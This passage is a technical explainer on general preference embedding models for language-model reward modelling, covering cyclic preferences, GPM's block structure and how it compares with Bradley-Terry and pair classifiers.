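With c = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry score. The Bradley-Terry fit to the running example had rewards of 0.64, 0.01 and 0, so its embeddings are (0.64, 1), (0.01, 1) and (0, 1). The score for A over B is 0.64 × 1 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.63, as before.

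If each embedding is drawn as a point, these three points lie on a horizontal line. In one block, the scores around a loop of three responses add up to twice the area of the triangle between their points, with a minus sign if the loop runs clockwise. Points on a line form a triangle with no area, so their scores sum to zero, which is why Bradley-Terry scores are additive. The triangle for the exact embedding of A, B and C has an area of 1.65, which gives the sum of 3.3.

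Preferences can be transitive even when the points don't lie on a line. The scores for responses D, E and F are transitive but not additive, and their embedding is D = (0.068, −0.20), E = (1, 0) and F = (0, 2.94). These vectors lie within an arc of about 161°, and going anticlockwise along it gives the order D, E, F. The vectors for A, B and C point at 0°, 90° and 211°. They surround the origin with no gap as large as 180°, so going anticlockwise from A leads through B and C back to A.

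This holds for any number of responses in one block, provided no two of them tie. If all the vectors lie on one side of some line through the origin, the preferences are transitive. Otherwise, some three of the responses form a cycle.

### Adding blocks and weights

With k blocks, the embedding has 2k numbers, and the score is a sum of k signed areas. GPM also multiplies each area by a weight:

s(a over b) = sum over blocks of λ × (a1·b2 − a2·b1)

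Here a1 and a2 are the two coordinates in a given block, and λ is the block's weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough blocks, the sum can reproduce any table of skew-symmetric scores.

They write the unweighted score as ⟨Ra, b⟩, the dot product of b with the vector Ra. The matrix R has 2k rows and columns. It is block-diagonal, which means that it is zero except for k small matrices along the diagonal:

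[ 0  −1 ]

[ 1   0 ]

Each of these blocks rotates its pair of coordinates 90° anticlockwise, from (a1, a2) to (−a2, a1). The dot product with (b1, b2) is then a1·b2 − a2·b1. Because R is zero outside these blocks, coordinates from different blocks are never multiplied together.

GPM keeps R fixed and learns only the vectors and the weights. The choice of R hardly restricts the model. Zhang and colleagues show that any skew-symmetric matrix that preserves vector lengths is R in rotated coordinates, and the learned vectors can include that rotation.

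The weights come from GPM's scale gate, which takes only the prompt as input and outputs a non-negative number for each block. Suppose one block contributes 0.8 and another −0.5 before weighting. If both weights are 1, the score is 0.3 and the probability is 57%. If the prompt raises the second block's weight to 3, the score becomes 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 and the probability drops to 33%. Zhang and colleagues intend the gate to adjust how much qualities such as helpfulness, instruction-following and creativity count for each prompt.

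GPM's weights are called eigenvalues by analogy with the decomposition of a score table. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric table are imaginary and come in pairs, +iλ and −iλ, and that GPM's weights correspond to the sizes λ. The table for the running example has eigenvalues 0, +2.26i and −2.26i, where 2.26 is the square root of 5.09, the sum of the squared scores. The analogy is loose because the gate does not take the responses as input, so it cannot compute the eigenvalues of their table.

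Zhang and colleagues also suggest that different blocks can capture different aspects of preference. Umer and colleagues trained a GPM with three blocks on Skywork-Reward, a public collection of preference data. They describe the blocks as roughly distinguishable: helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The scoring formula does not guarantee such a division. If two blocks have equal weights, infinitely many other embeddings give the same predictions but divide the score differently between the blocks. Preferences within a single block can also be cyclic, so a block is not a quality scale in the usual sense.

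### The same score in complex numbers

Treating each pair of coordinates as one complex number, a1 + i·a2, gives another way to write the score. Multiplying the complex conjugate of a by b gives

(a1 − i·a2)(b1 + i·b2) = (a1·b1 + a2·b2) + i·(a1·b2 − a2·b1)

To score one response over another, the model multiplies the complex conjugate of the first embedding by the second. The real part of the result is the dot product, which measures similarity, and the imaginary part is the preference score. In the running example, A is 1, B is 2i and C is −0.5 − 0.3i. The product for B over C is (−2i)(−0.5 − 0.3i) = −0.6 + i, whose imaginary part is the correct score of 1. With k blocks, each embedding is a list of k complex numbers, and the score is the weighted sum of the imaginary parts of the k products.

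### Two signs in the same paper

Anyone who implements GPM from the paper has to choose a sign, because Zhang and colleagues use both. They define the score as ⟨Ra, b⟩, which gives a1·b2 − a2·b1. Their expressiveness theorem and their formula for the implemented model use aᵀRb, which gives a2·b1 − a1·b2. Their complex-number example, sin(θi − θj) for responses at angles θi and θj, also has this second sign, as does the formula Umer and colleagues use. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) define the disc game with a matrix product that they equate to a1·b2 − a2·b1, but the matrix they print gives the negative.

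Either sign convention for the score works if the developer uses it throughout, because training can learn mirror-image vectors. Mixing the two reverses every preference, so 88% becomes 12%. A developer can check the sign by scoring the vector (1, 1) against (0, 1). These are Bradley-Terry embeddings with rewards of 1 and 0, so the score should be +1 under the convention a1·b2 − a2·b1.

### What unit-length vectors change

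The exact embeddings above have vectors of different lengths. GPM instead rescales every embedding to length 1, which keeps the scores bounded and training stable. With one block, the score is then

s(a over b) = λ × sin(angle from a to b)

Each response now has only its direction, and all responses to a prompt share the weight λ. No score can be larger than λ.

Under this restriction, one block can no longer exactly reproduce Bradley-Terry for responses with three or more different rewards. Bradley-Terry requires the points to lie on a line, but unit vectors lie on a circle, and a line crosses a circle at no more than two points. The model can come close by placing all the responses on a short arc and raising the weight, because the sine of a small angle is nearly equal to the angle in radians. Suppose the rewards are 4, 2 and 0, and each response's angle in radians is its reward divided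 by the weight. With a weight of 4, a reward gap of 2 gives a score of 1.92 and a gap of 4 gives 3.37. With a weight of 10, the scores are 1.99 and 3.89. Zhang and colleagues state that Bradley-Terry is a special case, which is true of their general definition but only approximately true of one block of their implemented model.

Unit length also limits which cycles the embeddings can represent. Let α, β and γ be the anticlockwise turns from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. In a cycle, each turn is less than 180° and the three add up to 360°. The angles 180° − α, 180° − β and 180° − γ are then positive and add up to 180°, so they are the angles of a triangle. Since sin(180° − α) = sin α, the law of sines implies that the three scores are the side lengths of such a triangle inscribed in a circle of diameter λ.

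The longest side of a triangle is always shorter than the other two together, so a three-way cycle fits one unit-length block only if its largest score is less than the sum of the other two. Any three positive scores that meet this condition fit, with λ equal to the diameter of the circle through the triangle's corners. The symmetric cycle meets it, since 0.87 is less than 1.73. The running example does not, because its largest score is 2 and the other two add up to 1.3.

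Failing the test does not mean that the model gets the cycle wrong. With a weight of 5 and the vectors for A, B and C at 0°, 19° and 185°, it predicts all three directions correctly:

| Preference | True probability | One unit-length block | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 84% | 65% |
| B over C | 73% | 77% | 50% |
| C over A | 57% | 61% | 35% |

The loss is 0.548, very close to the minimum of 0.543. Raising the weight further barely improves the fit. In this example, the restriction to unit length makes each predicted preference wrong by about four percentage points, whereas a scalar reward also gets the direction of one preference wrong.

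The limit also applies to transitive preferences if we ignore the signs of the scores. For D, E and F, the largest score is 2.94 and the other two add up to 0.40, so these scores fail the test by far more than those in the running example. A single unit-length block may therefore fit a moderately uneven cycle better than a transitive order in which one preference is much stronger than the others.

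A second block removes the problem for the running example, because only the whole embedding has to have length 1. The part of it in any one block can be shorter. With a weight of 4 on the first block, the following vectors reproduce the scores exactly, apart from rounding:

A = (0.5, 0, 0.87, 0), B = (0, 1, 0, 0), C = (−0.25, −0.15, 0.96, 0)

The first block holds the earlier embedding scaled by half, and the weight of 4 compensates for the scaling. The second block takes up the remaining length but adds nothing to any score, because its second coordinate is always zero. The same construction can also represent a Bradley-Terry model exactly.

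### Where the idea came from

The mathematics began in the theory of choice under risk. Standard expected utility theory gives each outcome a number and values a lottery by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability, so it cannot represent cycles. Skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of lotteries, and a person prefers x to y when φ(x, y) is positive. As with preference scores, swapping the two changes only the sign. Because φ is bilinear, its value for two lotteries is the probability-weighted average of its values for the pairs of outcomes they may produce.

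The decision theorist Peter Fishburn credited Germain Kreweras with first describing this representation, in 1961. In 1982 Fishburn worked out exactly which preferences have such a representation, as *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) recounts. If φ(x, y) is a difference u(x) − u(y), the theory reduces to expected utility, as *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) notes. Similarly, the embedding model reduces to Bradley-Terry when its score is a difference between two rewards.

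Fishburn thought that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. In one of his examples, four bets pay between $7,000 and $10,000, depending on which of four equally likely states occurs. The first bet pays $1,000 more than the second in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. The same is true of the second compared with the third, the third with the fourth, and the fourth with the first. Someone who cares more about three small advantages than one large disadvantage will prefer each bet to the next, and the fourth to the first. SSB utility cannot represent this cycle because all four bets offer the same four prizes with equal probability, so they count as the same lottery. Fishburn describes a related representation for such choices, which compares the payoffs of two bets in each state with a skew-symmetric function and averages the results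 over the states. Neither representation predicts how often people will choose each option or includes a learned vector for each one.

Vectors came in with models of games and sports. The blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published in 2016, gives each player two vectors, a blade for attack and a chest for defence. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, describe its two versions. The inner-product version scores a against b as

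a_blade · b_chest − b_blade · a_chest

This is exactly the unweighted embedding score, with the blade holding the first coordinate of every block and the chest holding the second. The distance version compares how far each player's blade is from the other's chest:

|b_blade − a_chest|² − |a_blade − b_chest|²

Expanding the squares in the distance version gives twice the inner-product score plus the difference between the two players' scalar ratings, each equal to |chest|² − |blade|². The distance version therefore already combined a ranking part with a part that can be cyclic.

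Duan and colleagues proposed a more general score with two learned matrices, Σ and Γ:

s(a over b) = aᵀΣb + aᵀΓa − bᵀΓb

The skew-symmetric matrix Σ governs the interaction between the players, and the other two terms measure each player's own strength. To keep Σ skew-symmetric during training, Duan and colleagues learn an unrestricted matrix and subtract its transpose. The inner-product version of blade-chest is the special case in which Γ is zero and Σ has a fixed form. Duan and colleagues present their model as more expressive, and the strength terms can make it so. With unrestricted vectors of the same even dimension, though, learning Σ adds no score tables that the fixed form can't produce, because a change of coordinates turns any skew-symmetric matrix into that form.

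Balduzzi and colleagues supplied a link to the decomposition into a ranking part and a cyclic part. Their multidimensional Elo rating of 2018 gives each player an ordinary rating and a vector of 2k numbers. The ratings are averages of the log-odds, as in HodgeRank, and the vectors approximate what the ratings leave over. They tested the version with one block on eight Go programs: seven variants of AlphaGo, the program developed by DeepMind, and an older program called Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle:

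| Match | Observed win rate | Elo | Elo with one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network over AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches, and the extended rating predicted all three correctly. Across all eight programs, the extended rating reduced the logistic loss from 1.41 to 1.27. It uses three numbers per program instead of Elo's one, so some improvement in fit was to be expected.

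The 2019 paper on the disc game presented a single block as a game. It also used the same kind of decomposition to plot populations of players in two dimensions, where a purely transitive population appears as a line and a cyclic one as a near-circle. Bertrand and colleagues observe that this paper decomposed win probabilities but gave no theorem for interpreting the resulting plot. They decomposed the log-odds into disc games without first separating out an Elo rating, and proved a result about when the main disc game is transitive. A separate rating is not strictly necessary, because a block with one constant coordinate can represent a rating.

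Zhang and colleagues applied the score to language models in GPM. The earlier models learn a separate vector for each player from that player's results, so they have no vector for a new player. GPM uses a language model to compute the vector from the text of the prompt and response, so it can score responses that never appeared in the training comparisons. A reward model needs this ability because language models keep producing new responses. The scale gate and the unit-length vectors are also part of GPM's design. Umer and colleagues explicitly describe GPM as a version of SSB utility with learned response embeddings.

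## Choosing the number of dimensions

A developer has to choose the number of blocks before training. One block was enough for the running example, but adding a fourth response can require more. The number required depends on the preferences and on whether the model has to match every probability or only predict the winner of each pair.

### How many blocks an exact fit needs

Put the preference scores among n responses in a table, with s(i over j) in row i and column j. Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about such tables. One states that n blocks can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of n responses. The proof assigns one block to each response. Response i has the coordinates (1, 0) in its own block. In the block of another response j, its first coordinate is 0 and its second is half of s(j over i). For the running example, this gives

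| Response | A's block | B's block | C's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0.15) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| C | (0, −0.15) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

For A over B, A's block contributes 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, B's block contributes 0 × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1, and C's block contributes nothing. The total is 2, the required score. For every pair, each response's own block supplies half of the score. This construction works for any table, but it uses six numbers per response where the running example needs two.

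The other theorem shows that half as many blocks, n/2, are enough if n is even. The proof factorises the table as UΛUᵀ, where U is orthogonal (its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other) and Λ consists of 2 × 2 blocks, each with its own size λ. The embedding of response i is row i of U, with each pair of coordinates multiplied by the square root of the corresponding λ. Bertrand and colleagues give the same factorisation for odd n, where n/2 is rounded down.

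Many tables need even fewer blocks. The minimum for an exact fit is half the rank of the table, where the rank is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each block produces a table of rank at most 2, so k blocks cannot produce a rank above 2k. Half the rank is also enough, because the factorisation has that many non-zero λs and the blocks with λ = 0 contribute nothing.

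Vadori and Savani (2023) point out in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that the rank of a skew-symmetric table is always even, because its non-zero eigenvalues come in pairs. A table of three responses therefore has rank 2 at most, which is why one block can fit any three responses. A Bradley-Terry table also has rank 2 for any number of responses, unless all the rewards are equal.

The first failures come with four responses, whose table can have rank 4. Call the fourth response W. One block can fit all the scores only if

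s(A over B) × s(C over W) − s(A over C) × s(B over W) + s(A over W) × s(B over C) = 0

Bradley-Terry scores always satisfy this equation. If people prefer W to each of A, B and C with a score of 1, or 73% of the time, the left-hand side is 2 × (−1) − (−0.3) × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3.3, so an exact fit requires two blocks. Apart from its sign, this is the sum of the scores around the loop A, B, C (2 + 1 + 0.3). When one response beats three others by the same score, one block can fit the table only if the scores among those three are additive, meaning that they sum to zero around the loop.

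### What unit length adds

The rank condition allows vectors of any length. GPM restricts them to length 1, but one extra block is always enough to restore an exact fit. The construction used for A, B and C in the previous section works for any exact embedding. It divides every vector by the length L of the longest one, multiplies every weight by L², and uses the first coordinate of the extra block to bring each vector up to length 1.

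The extra block is unnecessary when the number of responses, n, is even. The rows of U, which correspond to GPM's unit-length embeddings, already have length 1, so n/2 blocks with the λs as weights reproduce any table. For example, the table for responses A, B, C and W fits two blocks with weights of 2.53 and 1.31.

### Predicting only the winner

Accuracy depends only on predicting which response wins each pair, which can take far fewer blocks than matching the probabilities. Vadori and Savani relate the number of blocks needed to predict the winners to the sign-rank of the preference table, which is the lowest rank of any table whose entries have the same signs. They show that transitive preferences have sign-rank 2, so one block can predict every winner in a transitive order of any length. Bradley-Terry can do the same if its rewards are in the right order.

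The difference can be very large. Suppose people have a clear ranking of n responses and prefer the better one 73% of the time, no matter how far apart the two are. All scores are then 1 or −1. For even n the table has rank n, so an exact fit for 100 responses takes 50 blocks. With four responses, an exact fit takes two blocks, and the larger one on its own already comes close:

| Places apart in the ranking | True probability | Larger block alone | Bradley-Terry |
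|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 70% | 62% to 63% |
| 2 | 73% | 77% | 74% |
| 3 | 73% | 70% | 83% |

Both approximations predict every winner correctly. With 100 responses, the largest block still predicts every winner, but it gives the winner a probability of only 51% when the two responses are neighbours in the ranking and 78% when they are 50 places apart. The other 49 blocks correct these probabilities, much as the later terms of a Fourier series sharpen the edges of a square wave. A table can therefore need many blocks for accurate probabilities even if it contains no cycles.

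Training can get the signs wrong even when one number per response could represent them correctly. The Bradley-Terry fit to responses D, E and F ranked E above D, although people prefer D to both E and F. Vadori and Savani avoid such reversals by compressing the win rates until all wins count almost equally, fitting the Elo rating to the result, and then undoing the compression. This method ranks the three responses correctly because D has two wins, E has one and F has none.

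### A cycle below a response that beats everything

The response W matters even if the developer only cares about winners. For W to beat A, B and C in a single block, their vectors would all have to lie within the half-turn anticlockwise from W's. But the vectors of a three-way cycle surround the origin, so no half-turn contains them all, and W must lose to or tie with at least one of the three.

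A second block solves this:

A = (1, 0, 0, 1), B = (0, 2, 0, 1), C = (−0.5, −0.3, 0, 1), W = (0, 0, 1, 1)

The first block holds the earlier embedding of the running example, and W's components there are both zero. The second block is a Bradley-Terry model in which W has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. It adds 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 1 to W's score against each of the others and nothing to the scores among A, B and C, so the embedding reproduces all six scores exactly.

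With a single block, the model can get at most five of the six winners right. A scalar reward that ranks the responses in the order W, A, B, C also gets five right. Adding W therefore removes the accuracy advantage that one block had over Bradley-Terry on the cycle alone.

A developer who has the full table might try to save a block by factorising it and keeping only the larger part. The result for A, B, C and W is

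| Preference | True score | Larger block | Smaller block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 2.02 | −0.02 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| C over A | 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| W over A | 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| W over B | 1 | 1.15 | −0.15 |
| W over C | 1 | −0.05 | 1.05 |

The larger block accounts for 79% of the sum of squared scores, and no other single block has a smaller squared error. But it gets two of the six winners wrong, one more than a good scalar ranking does. Vadori and Savani give a more extreme example, a transitive game whose factorisation consists of two cyclic blocks. So the sizes of the blocks are a poor guide to how many blocks the model needs to predict winners.

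Huang and colleagues tested this case with trained models. From UltraFeedback they built sets of four responses, three in a cycle and a fourth that scored higher than the others on every criterion. A GPM with two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle, as the geometry predicts. The larger models first reached about 75% accuracy, the level expected from a model that recognises the dominant response and guesses on the other pairs, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model HRC completed the first stage faster than a GPM with four numbers and reached a higher final accuracy. Four numbers are enough to represent these preferences, so the GPM was less accurate because they are hard to learn, not because it had too few dimensions.

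### Which win patterns fit

In *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) prove that one block can represent a tournament if and only if the tournament is locally transitive. A tournament here records which response wins each pair, without ties or probabilities. It is locally transitive if, for every response, the responses it beats have a transitive order among themselves, and so do the responses that beat it.

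One-block patterns have this property because the responses that i beats all lie within a half-turn, and vectors within a half-turn are in a transitive order. The same is true of the responses that beat i.

The converse uses the fact that multiplying a response's vector by −1 reverses the outcomes of all its comparisons. Rajkumar and colleagues start with any response in a locally transitive tournament and reverse the outcomes between the responses it beats and all the others. They show that the result has no cycles, so Bradley-Terry embeddings can represent it. Multiplying the vectors of the responses that were originally beaten by −1 then restores the original tournament. In the cycle of A, B and C, for example, A beats only B. Reversing B's outcomes gives the order C, B, A, which the vectors C = (1, 1), B = (0, 1) and A = (−1, 1) represent. Changing B to (0, −1) restores the cycle.

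Only two patterns of preferences among four responses do not fit in one block. In both, three responses form a cycle, and the fourth either beats all three or loses to all three. Any larger tournament fits if it contains neither pattern. If a coin toss decided each pair, one block could represent 75% of tournaments with four responses, 37.5% with five, and about one in 190,000 with ten.

Real preferences are less disorderly. Rajkumar and colleagues examined 114 tournaments of 5 to 23 items from elections and from surveys about sushi, cars and other subjects, and found that 76 (two thirds) were locally transitive. For the others with up to nine items, they computed an upper bound and found that four or six numbers per item were enough. Plain rankings also count as locally transitive, so the 76 may include many tournaments without cycles. None of the examples they name involve responses from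 language models.

Patterns that need a second block can come from just three people. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) proves that majority votes among three people with strict rankings can produce any locally transitive tournament. Three people can also produce patterns that are not locally transitive. For example, if the three raters with the rotated rankings of A, B and C all put W first, the majority prefers W to A, B and C, which still form a cycle.

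Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences is intractable in general but easy for one-block patterns. Rajkumar and colleagues show that, for a locally transitive tournament, Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, finds an order of the responses around a circle. The best ranking follows this order from one of its n starting points, so a program can try them all.

For larger embeddings, Rajkumar and colleagues give only bounds, not a complete description. An embedding needs at least √n numbers to represent every tournament of n responses. For 100 responses, it needs at least ten numbers, or five blocks. Because this minimum grows with n, no fixed number of blocks is enough for every n. The bound concerns the worst tournaments, which have a highly regular structure that real preferences are unlikely to share.

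Their upper bound is more useful for an individual tournament. The construction starts with any ranking, which takes one block. For each response that beats a higher-ranked one, it adds a block to correct the ranking's wrong predictions about those wins. In that block, the response gets (c, 0) with a large c, the higher-ranked responses it beats get (0, 1), and all others get (0, 0). If only three responses beat any ranked above them, four blocks are enough, even with hundreds of responses.

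### Can a cycle leave no room for a dominant response?

Huang and colleagues use dominant responses to argue for HRC, which adds a scalar reward difference to a GPM score. According to the theorem they rely on, GPM can represent a cycle together with a response that beats all its members if and only if GPM has at least two blocks. The theorem also implies that, for any fixed number of blocks, there is a cycle that no embedding can represent together with such a response.

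With two or more blocks, the proof of the first part contradicts the second part. In that proof, the n members of the cycle are at equal angles around a circle in the first block and share one vector in the second block. The dominant response is zero in the first block and beats every member in the second. This works for every n, so four numbers per response are enough to represent a simple cycle of any length and a response that beats every member. Scaling the cycle's vectors to length 1 changes none of the winners, so the construction also works with GPM's unit-length vectors.

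The proof of the second part fixes the vectors of the cycle in advance. Each member has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) in every block, with the members' angles θ again spread evenly around the circle. The score of any new response against a member, summed over the blocks, is a sine wave in θ. A sine wave cannot be positive at all of these evenly spaced angles, so no new response can beat every member of the cycle.

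This proves only that one particular embedding of the cycle can't also include a dominant response, but the theorem is that no embedding can. The same cycle fits in a single block. With k identical blocks, the score between two members is k times the sine of the angle between them, and a single block with a weight of k gives the same score. The remaining blocks are then free, and representing the dominant response takes only one of them.

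A weaker claim is true. For any number of blocks, there are win patterns that fit but no longer fit after the addition of a response that beats everything. This follows from the results of Rajkumar and colleagues:

1. Take a pattern that does not fit in k blocks and has as few responses as possible. The √n bound guarantees that one exists.
2. Choose a response, and reverse the outcomes between the responses that beat it and all the others. The chosen response now beats everything.
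3. The new pattern does not fit either. If it did, multiplying the vectors of the reversed responses by −1 would give an embedding of the original pattern.
4. Remove the chosen response. The remaining pattern has fewer responses than the smallest one that does not fit, so it fits.

The remaining pattern is the three-way cycle for one block, but it must be more complicated than a simple cycle for two or more, because preferences between responses that aren't neighbours in the cycle also matter.

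One more block is always enough to represent the dominant response, because the existing responses can share the vector (0, 1) there while the new one gets (1, 0). HRC's reward does the same with one learned number instead of two. Whatever pattern an HRC model represents, a new response with a high enough reward beats every response in it. GPM lacks this property. In practice, Huang and colleagues clip the reward to a fixed range, so HRC has this property only if the range is wide enough for the reward to outweigh the cyclic scores.

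Their proof points to a risk in training. A trained model computes each response's vector without access to the responses it will be compared with. If the model has learned to place the responses in a cycle in the same directions in every block, no vector can beat the whole cycle, so the model cannot represent a better response that appears later. Training on comparisons that include responses that beat a whole cycle would discourage this arrangement.

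### From a finite table to a trained model

The proofs of the expressiveness theorems construct the vectors from a finite table in which every score is known. A reward model has to compute each vector from the text of the prompt and the response, usually for responses that were not in the training data. An embedding that fits a table exactly may therefore be useless for predicting preferences between new responses.

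Counting free parameters shows why. The scores among 100 responses consist of 4,950 separate numbers. Some changes to an embedding, such as rotating all the vectors, leave every score the same, so the number of parameters that matter is smaller than the number of coordinates:

| Model | Free parameters for 100 responses |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 99 |
| One block | 197 |
| Four blocks | 764 |
| 50 blocks | 4,950 |

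With 50 blocks, the embedding has as many free parameters as there are scores. It can then reproduce any table, including random errors in the votes, and the observed scores don't restrict the score of a missing pair. With fewer blocks, the scores of different pairs constrain each other, so the model can predict missing ones. A trained model is constrained further because the same language model produces all the vectors and tends to give similar texts similar vectors.

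Zhang and colleagues call their model "fully expressive", but that is true only if the number of blocks can grow with the number of responses. The largest embeddings they tested had eight numbers. Without the restriction to unit length, eight numbers can fit any table of nine responses, but not every table of ten, and a language model can produce far more than ten responses to a prompt.

A small embedding can still be exact for an unlimited number of responses if the preferences have a simple structure. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of products, each multiplying one quality of the first response by one quality of the second. If there are m such qualities, the table of scores has rank at most m, however many responses it contains. The theorems do not establish whether human preferences are close to this form, which is an empirical question.

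The developer therefore has to choose the number of blocks by testing. Two is a reasonable starting point, because it is the fewest that can represent a cycle among responses that all lose to a clearly better one. Adding blocks makes sense as long as the loss on held-out comparisons keeps falling. In benchmark tests by Zhang and colleagues, the largest embedding was not always the best. The held-out comparisons should involve new prompts and responses, because hiding some pairs among responses the model has already seen tests only whether it can fill in the missing comparisons between them.

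## Choosing between a scalar, an embedding, a hybrid and a pair classifier

A developer can train several kinds of model, including embeddings, on the same comparisons. The table compares these models for 16 responses to one prompt, which form 120 pairs.

| Model | Preferences it can represent | Does swapping the responses reverse the score? | Model runs to score every pair | Does it rank the responses? | Free parameters |
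|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | Additive only | Always | 16 | Yes | 15 |
| Weighted sum of several rewards | Additive only | Always | 16 | Yes | 15 |
| Embedding, one block | Additive, and some cycles | Always | 16 | No | 29 |
| HRC, one block | The same, plus cycles below a dominant response | Always | 16 | Only through its reward | 42 |
| Embedding, two blocks | All that HRC with one block can, and more | Always | 16 | No | 54 |
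| Kernel model | Any, with a flexible enough kernel | Always | 16 | No | Up to 120 |
| Pair classifier | Any | Only if the developer averages both orders | 120, or 240 in both orders | No | 120 |

The last column counts free parameters in the table of scores, as the previous section did for 100 responses. Restricting vectors to unit length would lower the counts for embeddings and HRC. A model with fewer free parameters needs fewer comparisons but fits fewer patterns of preference.

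### The cost of scoring every pair

Running the language model takes nearly all the compute used in scoring. Reward models and embedding models run once per response. Comparing a pair then takes one subtraction for a reward model, or a few multiplications per block for an embedding model. A pair classifier needs a separate run for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs among K responses. For 64 responses, that is 2,016 runs, or 4,032 if it runs each pair in both orders, compared with 64 for an embedding model.

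The runs of a pair classifier are also longer, because each one includes two responses. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens (the word pieces that a language model processes) and each response has 400. To compare every pair among 16 responses, an embedding model processes 9,600 tokens and a pair classifier processes 120,000, or 240,000 if it runs each pair in both orders. With only two responses, the advantage mostly disappears, because the embedding model processes 1,200 tokens and the pair classifier processes 1,000, or 2,000 in both orders.

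A developer who only wants the best response could run a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 responses. But if the preferences are cyclic, the winner depends on which responses meet first. In the running example, the response that sits out the first match always wins the tournament. If A meets B first, for instance, A wins and then loses to C.

### What Bradley-Terry recovers when preferences are not additive

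Pukdee and colleagues checked on synthetic preferences among 16 items that training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model when none fits exactly. They started with preferences that fit Bradley-Terry exactly, then altered them so that they no longer fit but the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. They trained a small neural network on samples from both versions:

| Comparisons | Preferences | Error in the rewards | Error in the probabilities |
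|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Additive | 0.24 | 6.9 points |
| 128 | Not additive | 0.25 | 10.2 points |
| 131,072 | Additive | 0.10 | 2.8 points |
| 131,072 | Not additive | 0.07 | 6.6 points |

In both versions, more data brought the rewards closer to the same target. The predicted probabilities remained much less accurate when the preferences were not additive, because part of that error comes from the model's assumption that they are, which more data cannot correct. Stable rewards are therefore not evidence that Bradley-Terry fits. A developer who trains the model on two large samples will get similar rewards from both, even if the preferences contain many cycles.

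Bradley-Terry may not fit if someone wrote the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent. Pukdee and colleagues prove a converse to their result about independent good and bad generators, showing that any preferences that fit Bradley-Terry could come from some pair of such generators. Editing is only a warning sign, because dependent pairs can also have additive preferences, and Pukdee and colleagues note that independence is difficult to test on text.

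Even a correct Bradley-Terry model needs data that cover the right comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage with a quantity they call connectivity. It is low if two reward functions can agree on the pairs in the training data and still disagree on the test responses. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback:

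| Training data | Average gap between rewards | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

SHP gave better results than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller reward gaps, which is consistent with its higher connectivity. The test labels came from another reward model and contain no cycles, so the experiment measures the effect of coverage rather than of wrongly assuming that preferences have no cycles.

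### Adding up rewards for separate qualities

Many developers try to capture more of what people want by grading several qualities separately. If the final score is a weighted sum, the result is still a Bradley-Terry model. With rewards r1, r2 and r3 and weights w1, w2 and w3, the score is

s(i over j) = [w1·r1(i) + w2·r2(i) + w3·r3(i)] − [w1·r1(j) + w2·r2(j) + w3·r3(j)]

Each bracket is a single number that depends on one response, so it is a reward. The weights can change with the prompt without producing a cycle, because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Only weights that change from pair to pair could produce one.

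Grades on separate criteria can contain enough information to reproduce a rater's choices, but adding them up can discard it. An example is the rater who prefers the answer that is better on at least two of three criteria. Suppose the best answer on each criterion gets 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1. For accuracy, tone and brevity, A gets 3, 1 and 2 points, B gets 2, 3 and 1, and C gets 1, 2 and 3. The rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but each total is 6, so a plain sum predicts three ties. If accuracy counts double, the totals are 9, 8 and 7, and the model predicts the order A, B, C, which is still wrong about A and C.

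*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracts separate rewards from ordinary comparisons, without grades for each quality. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers (2,048 for the small model Gemma-2B). For every comparison, the method subtracts the rejected response's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. A response's reward for each direction is the dot product of its list with that direction.

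For a new user, the method weights the directions by how well each one predicts a small sample of that user's choices. The weighted sum is a single direction, so each user gets one scalar reward, which makes their modelled preferences transitive. The vectors in this method describe what a rater cares about. The method never multiplies the vectors of two responses together, which is the step that lets a preference embedding represent cycles.

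In tests with a Gemma-2B reward model, the best of the first 100 directions predicted 96% of comparisons about humour and 80% of those about user-friendliness, while a conventional single reward predicted 69% and 51%. Luo and colleagues used the test results to choose the best direction for each quality, which inflates the method's scores. With about 80 comparisons per quality, the best of 100 random guessers would score about 64%, so selection explains only part of the difference.

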